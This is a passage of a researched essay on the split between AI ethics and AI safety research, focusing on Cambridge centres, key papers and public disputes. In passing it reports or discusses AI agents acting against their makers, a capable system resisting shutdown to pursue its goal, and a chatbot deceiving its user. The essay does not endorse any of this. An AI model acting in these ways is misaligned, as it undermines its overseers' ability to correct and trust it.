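Without the labels, people would still disagree about the intrusion. One source of disagreement, which Stix and Maas (2021) identified years earlier in *Bridging the Gap*, is whether the observed failures of present systems are small-scale proof of the trouble that advanced AI might cause, or whether such extrapolation is unwarranted. Given the same account of what happened, a safety researcher may see the agents as an early example of machines that act against their makers' wishes. An ethics researcher may see a company that ran a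 dangerous test badly, and may ask who compensates the victims and who allowed the company to run such tests on its own authority.

They would also disagree about priorities. Suppose a regulator can afford one more team of inspectors. The team could audit hiring tools and prevent 10,000 unfair rejections a year, or it could inspect the laboratories' test environments and reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people by one in a million. The second option would save 8,000 lives on average, which most people would rank above preventing 10,000 unfair rejections. But if the inspectors reduced the chance by only one in a billion, the average would be eight lives. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so one official may act on the estimate while another refuses to use it.

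Prunkl and Whittlestone list further disagreements of this kind. Some are moral, such as whether people have special duties to those alive today or to the worst off in society. Others are factual, such as how fast AI will progress and whether anyone can usefully influence systems that do not exist yet. Better labels will not end these disagreements, since the labels did not cause them, but people can at least argue about the points on which they actually disagree.

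### The case for studying the next 5–15 years

Whittlestone wanted researchers to work on the gap between the two clusters, and her project on intermediate advances in AI was an attempt to do so. The University of Cambridge announced that the project's first six to twelve months would be spent on a research agenda and on methods for studying mid-term futures. The reasoning appears in *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an unsigned essay on the same university website.

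The essay relies on the Collingridge dilemma: people can hardly predict a technology's effects before it is well developed, and by the time the effects are clear it is often too late to change them. Work on current AI tends to come too late. People recognised bias and privacy as serious problems only after well-publicised mistakes, such as racial bias in software that rated prisoners for parole. Work on human-level AI has the prediction problem, because its assumptions are so broad that they give little guidance on what to do today. The essay looks for a "sweet spot" about 5–15 years ahead, where effects are close enough to current trends to prepare for but are not yet entrenched.

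Some of the essay's examples combine the two camps' concerns, with causes familiar to ethics researchers and harms on the scale that safety researchers study. Algorithmic bias, unemployment caused by technology and the concentration of power in technology companies might together lock in far more extreme global inequality. Language models that run fake online personas might corrupt public information. AI in critical infrastructure could manage resources better, but an accident there could kill many people.

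Finding the sweet spot also requires new methods. Existing ways of exploring the future tend to favour either deep expertise or broad participation, and the essay calls for combining the two. CFI's *Futures and foresight* listed two relevant projects: Whittlestone's work on mid-term effects and Intelligence Rising, a scenario tool in which governments, companies and civil society interact as AI develops.

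Baum's 2020 paper expressed the same hope as a hypothesis that an intermediate period matters both to people who care mainly about current AI and to people who care mainly about advanced AI. His best example was autonomous weapons. Critics of these weapons objected that AI at the time could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Medium-term AI might be able to, so the critics have a reason to think about it now. People worried about human-level AI have a different reason to think about the medium term, because engineers would design and build human-level AI during those years.

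Baum also acknowledged that the medium term could be a "dead zone", too uncertain for one camp and too unimportant for the other. He did not ask members of either camp what they thought, so the hypothesis is a claim about what they ought to find important.

Another difficulty is that part of what the Cambridge essay treats as the mid-term is already the present. The essay cites work from 2020, so its window runs from about 2025 to 2035, and researchers who follow its advice now have to keep moving the window forward. The advice would be less useful if AI progressed too quickly for researchers to finish a study of the middle period before it was over.

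### Backing the same policy for different reasons

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to see the connections between their subjects. Charlotte Stix, a doctoral student at Eindhoven who was also coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI, and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas asked for less, proposing that the camps adopt an "incompletely theorized agreement". In such an agreement, an idea from constitutional law, people settle on a particular rule and leave aside the theory behind it. This suits cases in which a shared practical problem is urgent and nobody can resolve the deeper disagreement soon. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one example.

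They suggested four areas where the camps could agree on policy:

- Publication of AI research. One camp may worry about criminals and abuse of vulnerable people, the other about the open development of advanced systems, but both could support more caution about misuse.
- Military AI. Activists, lawyers and groups from both sides, including the Future of Life Institute (FLI), had already campaigned together.
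- Public debate. Both camps need people to be able to tell true information from false.
- Personal autonomy. Limits on opaque tools that shape people's behaviour would protect citizens now. They would also make it harder for one generation to fix its values permanently on all later ones.

Stix and Maas base their case for unity partly on history. In 2003 a public quarrel between the nanotechnologists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced their field to a caricature, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to influence policy. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. Scientists united in opposing anti-ballistic missiles helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Stix and Maas chose these cases to illustrate their point, and the fields differed in more than their unity, so the history is suggestive at most. Their more persuasive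 argument is that officials may start to treat a divided community as a collection of interest groups.

Stix and Maas acknowledged that an agreement without shared reasons can collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can also cut short a conversation that would have led both camps to a better policy. Worst of all, people may agree on something as vague as "responsible AI development" and believe they have settled a policy. Stix and Maas therefore wanted agreements on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

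Ethics researchers could support a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents because it would expose discrimination, and safety researchers could support it because it would expose a loss of control. But the law would have to define "serious". A definition limited to break-ins and deaths would leave out a biased hiring tool, while one that included every biased tool might leave inspectors no time to study the next break-in. The theoretical disagreement would then become a dispute over the wording of a bill that both camps wanted, which legislators can often settle.

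### Rival proposals and objections

Baum had proposed in 2018 that the important division was between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its intellectual interest, and "societalists", who develop it to benefit society. Both the near-term and long-term camps had societalist members. Baum rewrote a passage by Kate Crawford, who had called talk of an existential threat a distraction, so that it criticised people who celebrate AI as a triumph of science and ignore its effects on society.

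He thought societalists could work together to persuade more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, do technical research that makes any kind of AI safer, and help governments build expertise that would still be useful later. He advised them to emphasize current AI, since that is what most AI researchers and officials care about.

Ethics researchers have some reason to be wary of this plan. Baum expected that some of the people it attracted would come to appreciate the ethical argument for the long term and so enlarge the long-term faction too. He presented this as a gain for both sides, but an ethics researcher could see it as using her subject to recruit for someone else's. The 2019 Cambridge essay is less open to this complaint, because it proposes that safety researchers learn from present work and does not mention recruiting.

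Risk managers deal with unlike risks differently, by estimating how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Bias is very likely and harms many people moderately, while the loss of control over AI may be unlikely but would be disastrous. A chemical company can plan for a spill next month and for the end of its business model in thirty years without deciding which is the real problem. The method also separates a risk from the politics of talking about it, since a danger may be real even if a company exaggerates it to win favourable regulation.

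Some critics reject this separation. They think the choice of which risks to measure already favours certain people, and that putting a number on extinction risk makes a story they distrust look respectable. A chart of risks will not persuade them. But the separation is still useful to everyone else, because doubting someone's motives is a reason to check the estimate and cannot replace checking it.

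The most practical objection is that even closely connected questions compete for money and attention. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, answered this from the safety side. She saw a real conflict over media coverage. Most articles on advanced AI were alarmist, and she would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence and cover current systems. But she argued that donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk funded safety because they cared about advanced AI, and would not otherwise have paid for work on present harms. She also argued that the safety field was too small to drain talent from other fields and attracted different people.

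Her argument about funding fits some of Cambridge's grants. Stiftung Mercator's grant for work on inequality and FLI's grants for AI safety probably wouldn't have gone to the other camp. The argument doesn't fit CFI's core grant, the only one meant to bring the camps together. That grant was a fixed sum open to both, so they had to compete for it, and a postdoctoral post on fairness used money that could have paid for one on value alignment.

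Krakovna wrote when the safety field was small, and later evidence is only partly reassuring. Häggström describes two early studies of whether safety crowds out ethics. Grunewald (2023) found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially after the open letters on extinction that spring. Friedrich (2023) found in an experiment that people who had first read about AI safety supported action on ethics problems more strongly. Häggström warns that many other things changed in 2023, and neither study could show what a particular foundation would have funded if safety had been less prominent.

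The Cambridge argument only partly answers the objection. If an inspectorate for hiring tools also prepares officials for more advanced systems, the same money serves both camps, and Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions help people find such projects. But when work serves only one camp, someone still has to choose what to fund, and accepting that the issues are connected does not help them decide.

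### Where the argument came from

If sharing a centre had produced the argument, most of the people who made it should have worked in the same centre. Only the 2019 essay fits this well. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote it, were running the two Cambridge centres and came from different sides of the divide. But they wrote it at a journal's invitation, and it was about a separation they saw across the field.

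Prunkl and Whittlestone worked at different universities and contributed equally to their paper. Both said they mostly studied the medium-to-long-term effects of near-to-medium-term AI, so they shared a neglected research focus before writing it and did not represent opposite camps. Their collaboration is another example of the ties between AI:FAR and FHI.

Stix and Maas had even less to do with Cambridge. Maas was on a doctoral grant from the University of Copenhagen during most of the writing and joined CSER only for the final re-editing, according to the university's record of *Bridging the gap*. They did thank Haydn Belfield and Whittlestone, both of AI:FAR, for comments, along with Prunkl and Baum. Baum, who was at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States, had published his own proposal before Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published theirs.

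The argument therefore came from a small network of people at several institutions, most of them from the safety side or from between the two camps. Some were at Cambridge, and CFI gave Whittlestone time to work on the argument. They were mostly calling for things they thought were missing. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted conferences and journals to host debates on basic disagreements, and Stix and Maas wanted policy cooperation that had hardly begun. Nobody presented CFI as an example of ethics and safety researchers having already changed one another's work.

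### How later work has treated it

Most later writers have accepted that the issues are connected, but several have accepted only that part of the argument. Häggström cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on the continuities between the fields, and adds that large language models have made these especially obvious. The same chatbot can repeat a stereotype and deceive its user. He still uses the names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" because they describe a real division of labour.

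AlgorithmWatch, an organisation on the ethics side, takes short-term, mid-term and long-term risks seriously in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), but objects to the outsized attention superintelligence receives while existing models urgently need governance. Its own work focuses on the present and the near future. The 2019 essay is compatible with this position, since a group can accept that long-term risks matter and still choose to work on present ones.

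Research on the literature as a whole has given firmer support to the idea that the two fields are connected. Roytburg and Miller found from co-authorship data that the camps seldom write together, and in 2025 they argued for shared research programmes and venues. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analysed 3,555 papers from both fields and found several research problems in common. They recommend that people work together on these "bridging problems". They also found that ethics researchers have long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers mostly try to anticipate what AI could do. Prunkl and Whittlestone had already described much the same contrast as a difference in the certainty and extremity of the impacts studied.

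Seven years after Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh called the divide a mistake, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as persistent. They hope that work on particular problems will bring the two sides together. This may work better than a general appeal to read one another's work, because it gives people something to do together.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a more sceptical argument: if the leading arguments for extinction by AI are weak, immediate harms gain in relative priority, as do causes such as poverty and global health. Häggström, who takes the risk seriously, agrees that if it were a fantasy, there would be a strong case for moving the money elsewhere. Two researchers who disagree about the strength of the arguments for extinction could agree on all four of Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions and still advise a foundation to fund different things.

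## Where Cambridge researchers disagreed in public

In January 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh urged researchers on near-term and long-term concerns to read each other's work. About a year later, in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), Cave criticised the concept of intelligence, which most research on long-term risk takes for granted. He examined how people have used the concept, rather than what intelligence is, and concluded that they have often used it to justify the power of some groups over others. Several of his colleagues at the two Cambridge centres later published their own criticisms or defences of long-term risk research. If the two sides persuaded each other, it would probably show in these texts, because people who change their minds usually argue differently afterwards.

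### Ranking people by intelligence

Cave began with Plato, who thought philosophers should rule the ideal state. Plato's pupil Aristotle held that people with more reason were born to rule and that those without it were slaves by nature. This view was not dominant over the next two thousand years, when Christian Europe valued piety above mental ability and justified kings by divine or inherited right. It regained its appeal in the seventeenth century, when Europeans wanted a moral justification for conquering and enslaving other peoples. In the nineteenth, the English scientist Francis Galton argued that mental ability was hereditary and determined success in life. He coined the word "eugenics" for improving human stock by selective breeding.

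Psychologists then used intelligence tests to put numbers on such rankings. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet designed a test to find children who needed special education. American psychologists active in the eugenics movement turned it into a scale for ranking everybody, and tested 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to place "Nordic" people at the top and black Americans at the bottom. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter American immigration laws.

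Cave thought this history still affected debates about AI. In a 2014 newspaper article, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". The Future of Life Institute (FLI) repeated the claim in an open letter that about 8,000 people signed. Cave answered that intelligence tests do not measure creativity, wisdom or altruism, and that for most of the past two thousand years people would have thought the claim false. He was criticising people close to his own centre, since Russell led CFI's Berkeley spoke and CFI's founders had said in 2015 that they would build on an agenda from an FLI conference.

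Cave also thought that the old association between intelligence and status misdirects people's fears. Commentators worry about lawyers losing work to machines, although much research suggests that AI is more likely to hurt people who are already marginalised. He explained the fear of superintelligence in a similar way, arguing that a culture that has long believed the cleverest are entitled to rule will easily imagine cleverer machines enslaving everyone else. Kate Crawford had observed that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were affluent white men, and Cave suggested that this group had the most to lose from machines with a better claim to intelligence. People already oppressed by those who claim to be superior might worry less. He offered this only as a possibility and cited no survey of who fears what.

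### Robots that look white

In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal applied the same history to pictures of intelligent machines. They searched Google for images of "artificial intelligence" in April 2020, using an anonymous browser so that their search history would not affect the results. All the human hands and humanoid robots among the top results were white. In film, white actors played the Terminator, RoboCop and the androids of *Blade Runner*. The only Hispanic robot that Cave and Dihal found in American film and television was Bender, from the cartoon *Futurama*, who has a white voice actor.

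Cave and Dihal cite experiments in which people reacted to a robot's apparent race much as they react to a person's. In one group of studies, 53% to 70% of participants assigned a robot the race that matched its colouring, even though they could answer that race did not apply. In a video game where the task was to shoot only armed targets, players showed a similar bias against robots coloured black and against black people.

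Cave and Dihal argued that people who have learned to associate intelligence, professional work and power with whiteness will imagine a machine with those qualities as white. They also suggested that a white robot servant lets a white audience picture a life of leisure without the women of colour who now do much of the domestic work. They found the simplest explanation, that white designers make human-like machines white without thinking about it, insufficient because white authors have often given alien invaders East Asian features.

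The evidence that the machines look white is fairly strong for Britain and America, even though the image search consisted of two queries. The explanations are harder to check, as Cave and Dihal acknowledged by quoting a scholar who describes such work as "more interpretive than tangible". In her commentary *More than Skin Deep* (2021), Park extended their argument rather than disputing it, asking for further research on how gender and other characteristics combine with whiteness in AI.

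Cave and Dihal wrote that these pictures could strengthen the prejudices behind them, place machines above marginalised people in an existing hierarchy, and frame debate around the risks to white middle-class men. Only the last of these harms bears directly on AI safety, and it concerns which risks people notice.

### Where a fear comes from and whether it is justified

Explaining why people fear something does not show whether the danger is real. Someone may be afraid of flying because of a film and still be about to board an unsafe aircraft. Cave made this point himself in *AI vs IQ*, a review of a book on the technological singularity, the idea that machines will soon become so intelligent that human history enters an unfathomable new phase. He wrote that he used to be a sceptic, mainly because of the "quasi-religious awe" around the subject. Believers seemed to him to be repeating old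 fantasies of immortality and omnipotence in the language of technology.

Cave had since been overcoming his scepticism. People dreamed of flying for thousands of years before they could do it, so an idea can attract fantasies and still come true. The book reprinted an article by the philosopher David Chalmers on the "intelligence explosion". Chalmers's premise is that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and that each improvement might arrive faster than the last. Cave came to think there was good reason to take such ideas seriously. In the review Cave, a leading member of CFI, describes changing his mind on the main question dividing the camps, but he names Chalmers as his model and mentions no safety researcher from Cambridge.

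Cave's history of intelligence does not refute the argument that a capable system would resist shutdown to reach its goal. That argument does not depend on the system or anyone else believing that the system deserves to rule. Cave did not discuss it or cite Nick Bostrom, its best-known advocate. His paper was seven pages long and had a different aim. He took no position on the science of general intelligence and called it "quixotic" to suggest that people should give up the word "intelligence".

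His critique does weaken some of the argument's language. If intelligence is not a single quantity, we cannot infer what a machine could do from the claim that it is "more intelligent than us". Safety researchers can avoid this problem by naming abilities, such as breaking into computers or persuading voters, and asking what a system could achieve with each. The history also gives a reason to distrust the vividness of the robot uprising story, which may reflect old ideas about masters and slaves. In a talk reported by CSaP, Cave made the similarly limited claim that "doomsday" views of AI stem in part from how people understand intelligence.

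### Criticism from inside CSER

A researcher at CSER helped to write one of the harshest critiques of existential risk research. On 28 December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and Luke Kemp, of CSER, published a paper about their own field. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", a group of ideas that they traced to Bostrom's early papers. It combines three beliefs:

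- Transhumanism, the view that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond the human, for example as modified people or digital minds.
- Total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total of well-being, no matter whose it is or when they live.
- Strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

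Together, these beliefs imply that the future matters far more than the present. Bostrom had estimated that descendants who colonised the surrounding galaxies could run 10³⁸ simulated conscious beings per century. If an action raised the chance of that future by one in a billion billion, it would add 10²⁰ expected lives, more than ten billion times the number of people now alive. Cremer and Kemp found no principled guidance in this approach on when to put living people first.

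The approach also affects what counts as an existential risk. Under Bostrom's definition, failing to reach "technological maturity" is an existential catastrophe, so a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would fall in the same category as one that went extinct in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expected many people to disagree.

Their evidence that the approach is unrepresentative was mostly indirect. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism and judges actions by their results. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that an unpopular view may be correct, but they objected to a field relying on a few people's values when it studies the fate of everyone. They proposed studying how humanity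 might die out separately from what its future should be like, recruiting a more diverse group of researchers, and deciding policy democratically.

Cremer and Kemp's critique raised a question that ethics researchers usually ask about AI systems, which is whose values an apparently neutral analysis contains. Cave had asked it about intelligence, and Kemp asked it about existential risk, the central concept of CSER, where he worked. Cremer and Kemp also listed the field's rich donors, among them Jaan Tallinn, CSER's co-founder. CSER was not committed to a single approach. Shahar Avin and his colleagues had already published an alternative that classified global catastrophes by the vital systems they threaten and the ways they spread. Cremer and Kemp regarded such alternatives as marginal in the field, counting 24 citations for one of them and 1,046 for two of Bostrom's papers.

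They also warned that research on catastrophe might backfire if governments used it to justify dangerous emergency measures. The two camps can argue about this risk regardless of when a catastrophe might happen. A surveillance system that a state builds to prevent a future disaster would harm people as soon as it was in use, and ethics researchers already study such systems.

### The replies to Cremer and Kemp

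Cremer (2021) described the paper's reception in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. She posted it on a forum for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose donors support much existential risk research. She reported that more than 20 people had reviewed the paper and that the published text was the 28th version. She and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors". Some reviewers had tried to prevent publication, she wrote, largely because they feared that it would offend donors. She did not name them and said she did not know whether their fears were justified.

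Several people involved in funding replied on the forum that they welcomed criticism. One offered to fund more of it, another promised that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions in any decision he made, and a third said that whoever had issued the warning did not speak for Open Philanthropy. Such assurances are easy to give after publication, and they don't show what a younger researcher with an unpublished draft could have expected. But Cremer did not report losing a grant, so her account is evidence of fear and pressure within the field, not of punishment.

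Others disputed the argument. One commenter accepted Cremer and Kemp's description of the techno-utopian approach but thought they had often asserted its faults without arguing for them. The commenter said they had dismissed differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, without giving the case for it, and had not explained how a democratic process would include future generations, who cannot vote. The commenter also objected to their openness to a future without industry, in which the commenter expected infant and child mortality of 48.6%. A defender replied that stopping particular technologies does not mean opposing progress, and pointed out that many jurisdictions already ban government use of facial recognition.

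Another reader saw no harm in a field with unusual values, since different moral communities can specialise in different problems. This argument works as long as the field's conclusions affect only people who share those values, but Cremer and Kemp were worried about advice to governments. The objection about future generations is harder for them to answer, because a vote among living people represents only those people, and protecting people who do not yet exist is one of the main reasons for studying extinction.

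The paper was still welcome in the wider field after the dispute. Open Book Publishers reissued it in 2024 as the second chapter of a collection, followed by Avin's classification of global catastrophes, written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Martin Rees and others. In the new version's opening highlights, Cremer and Kemp wrote that the dominant approach suits elites who themselves contribute to existential risk.

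### The quarrel of 2023

In March 2023 many leading AI scientists signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That summer the editors of *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They described warnings of extinction as "fearmongering narratives" and argued that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

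Huw Price, CFI's former Academic Director, and Matthew Connelly, who had just become director of CSER, replied on 22 July in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). They called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, and pointed out that the risks are connected. For example, if algorithms that keep people hooked on their devices are contributing to a mental health crisis, societies will find it harder to deal with any other threat. They cited the 2019 essay by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh and named CFI as an institution that had tried to include both kinds of concern since its launch.

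Price and Connelly's main argument was that anyone who wants to dismiss an extinction risk needs extremely good evidence, because a mistaken dismissal would be so harmful. An emergency department similarly tests many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending one heart attack patient home is far worse than wasting a blood test, whereas a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price and Connelly said they were not taking a side on whether the risk was real, but wrote that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to rule it out.

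Price later condensed this into the slogan "big bang, low bar". He used commercial aviation as a rough standard. It has about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumed, three serious accidents a year, or about one per ten million flights. He called this rate a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk for a technology that might cause human extinction. Even a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average.

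The principle is a good argument against dismissing a risk but is much less useful for setting priorities. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches of the Space Shuttle. With a crew of seven, that is an average of 0.00007 deaths per launch. A threat that could kill eight billion people would need a probability of about one in 100 trillion to have the same average. Nobody can show that a speculative danger is that unlikely, so a great many would pass the test. Remedies such as emergency powers could pass it too, if Cremer and Kemp are right that these powers can themselves lead to catastrophe.

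Price treated the editors' remarks about technology firms as an attack on scientists' motives. The editors were also making a claim about the warnings' effects, which could be true even if every scientist who signed the open letter was sincere. An argument about the burden of proof does not address that claim. The relevant evidence would be what regulators did after the warnings.

In October *Nature* printed a letter from Price and Connelly, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*. Later that month Price published his longer article. He had dropped the July version's remark that the critics' assumption was absurd, and added that time and money are limited, so people have to choose. He thought a joined-up approach would reduce inefficient specialisation, and noted that two other academics, Sætra and Danaher, had recently made similar points. The revision moved him towards the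 critics' concern about resources, though he still called *Nature*'s dismissiveness "little short of reckless". He did not attribute the change to anyone at CFI.

Cave spoke about catastrophe at the launch of the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) that November. ITV News' *University of Cambridge launches AI research centre to ensure technology benefits humanity* reported the launch alongside that month's international summit on AI safety and a warning from the Centre for AI Safety that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. According to the BBC's *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity*, Cave gave a different warning, that technology could easily provoke "the collapse of democracy and all-out war", and said people needed to take such possibilities seriously. He called disruptive technologies "double-edged swords" and said the last industrial revolution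 had brought longer lives but had also fuelled fascism, communism and colonial expansion.

These are disasters on the scale that safety researchers study, but Cave expected them to come about through politics rather than a machine escaping its makers' control. His position was compatible with what he had written about superintelligence in 2020 and with much of CSER's work, especially Connelly's interest in nuclear war.

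### How the centre describes itself now

In 2023, Price defended CFI as a centre for both short-term and long-term risks. Cave described its purpose differently when Kerry McInerney interviewed him for The Good Robot, the podcast she presents with Eleanor Drage. In the episode *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, he said the centre's mission was to make the AI revolution go well, which he explained as "justice, sustainability, prosociality, and so on". He also said he had been running CFI for "the last 10 years or so", which dates the interview to about 2026. He may have chosen his examples for the audience of a feminist podcast, much as Ó hÉigeartaigh stressed long-term safety when he announced CFI to FLI's readers.

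Most of the interview was about the origins of the term "artificial intelligence". Cave said that the field's founders in the 1950s could have chosen another name, such as cybernetics, and that "artificial intelligence" lasted because it drew on much older stories of immense power. European colonists had used the contrast between the artificial and the natural to claim land from people they considered uncivilised. Cave had developed the argument with Kanta Dihal in a new book. McInerney also mentioned a study of AI scientists on screen that she had written with Drage, Cave and Dihal, which is further evidence that researchers on the ethics side worked closely together.

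The Good Robot podcast's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods* also introduces two critics of long-term risk research, who object that the field privileges human intelligence above other species and treats genocides as less important than mass extinctions. The introduction says they "have pointed out" serious problems, which suggests that the presenters agreed. Inviting CFI's safety researchers to reply would have better tested whether the two groups could argue in public, but inviting a critic is normal for an interview programme.

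Not all CFI members take this view of intelligent machines. Henry Shevlin, who is listed as a member of AI:FAR, told the presenters of another podcast that AI already has "a kind of 'agency'" and pointed to coding agents that improve themselves, according to Wisdom of Crowds' *Just How Worried Should We Be About AI?*. One presenter preferred to treat AI systems as powerful tools that can fail disastrously. Shevlin disagreed and argued that AIs should at some point be considered as moral entities. This concern is about harm to the machines, so it belongs to neither camp.

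Rachel Adams, CFI's Executive Director, has so far set an aim that almost anyone there could accept. When the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced her appointment, she said she wanted to help ensure that "the future of AI is shaped in the public interest". Her book *The New Empire of AI*, on global inequality, shows her own priorities more clearly. But a director's earlier research does not determine what a centre will do, just as CFI's beginnings at CSER did not keep its programmes focused on AI safety.

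### What staff said about working together

Disputes are over-represented in print, because researchers write to *Nature* when an editorial annoys them but not when they have a useful conversation with a colleague. Universities tend to do the opposite and quote people who are pleased to be working together. So neither the quarrels of 2023 nor Dorian Peters's remark at the ITH launch that she found no tribalism there is enough to show how divided CFI was.

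Price's account is more credible because he had left his post and could have been critical. He wrote that CFI had explicitly sought to include short-term and long-term concerns, and added that this was "certainly true" of the centre. But he was describing what he had tried to do as director, and he used it to support one side of an argument. Neither he nor Peters gives an example of a colleague from one camp changing the mind of someone in the other.

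Cremer's account is more detailed and was riskier to publish, which makes it more credible on the pressure she felt. But it concerns effective altruists and their donors. She does not discuss relations between CFI's ethics programmes and AI:FAR, so her account is not evidence that Cambridge's ethics and safety researchers got on badly.

Acknowledgements are weaker evidence, but they list people who read a draft. Price and Connelly thanked Haydn Belfield of AI:FAR and Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER, so readers from the safety side saw their defence of a centre for both camps. Cave thanked Dihal, Rune Nyrup and Shevlin, among others, for comments on his paper about intelligence. Shevlin's name is the most interesting, because he belongs to a safety programme and the paper criticises the fear of superintelligent machines. He later defended the idea that machines have agency of their own,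 which Cave's paper neither asserts nor denies.
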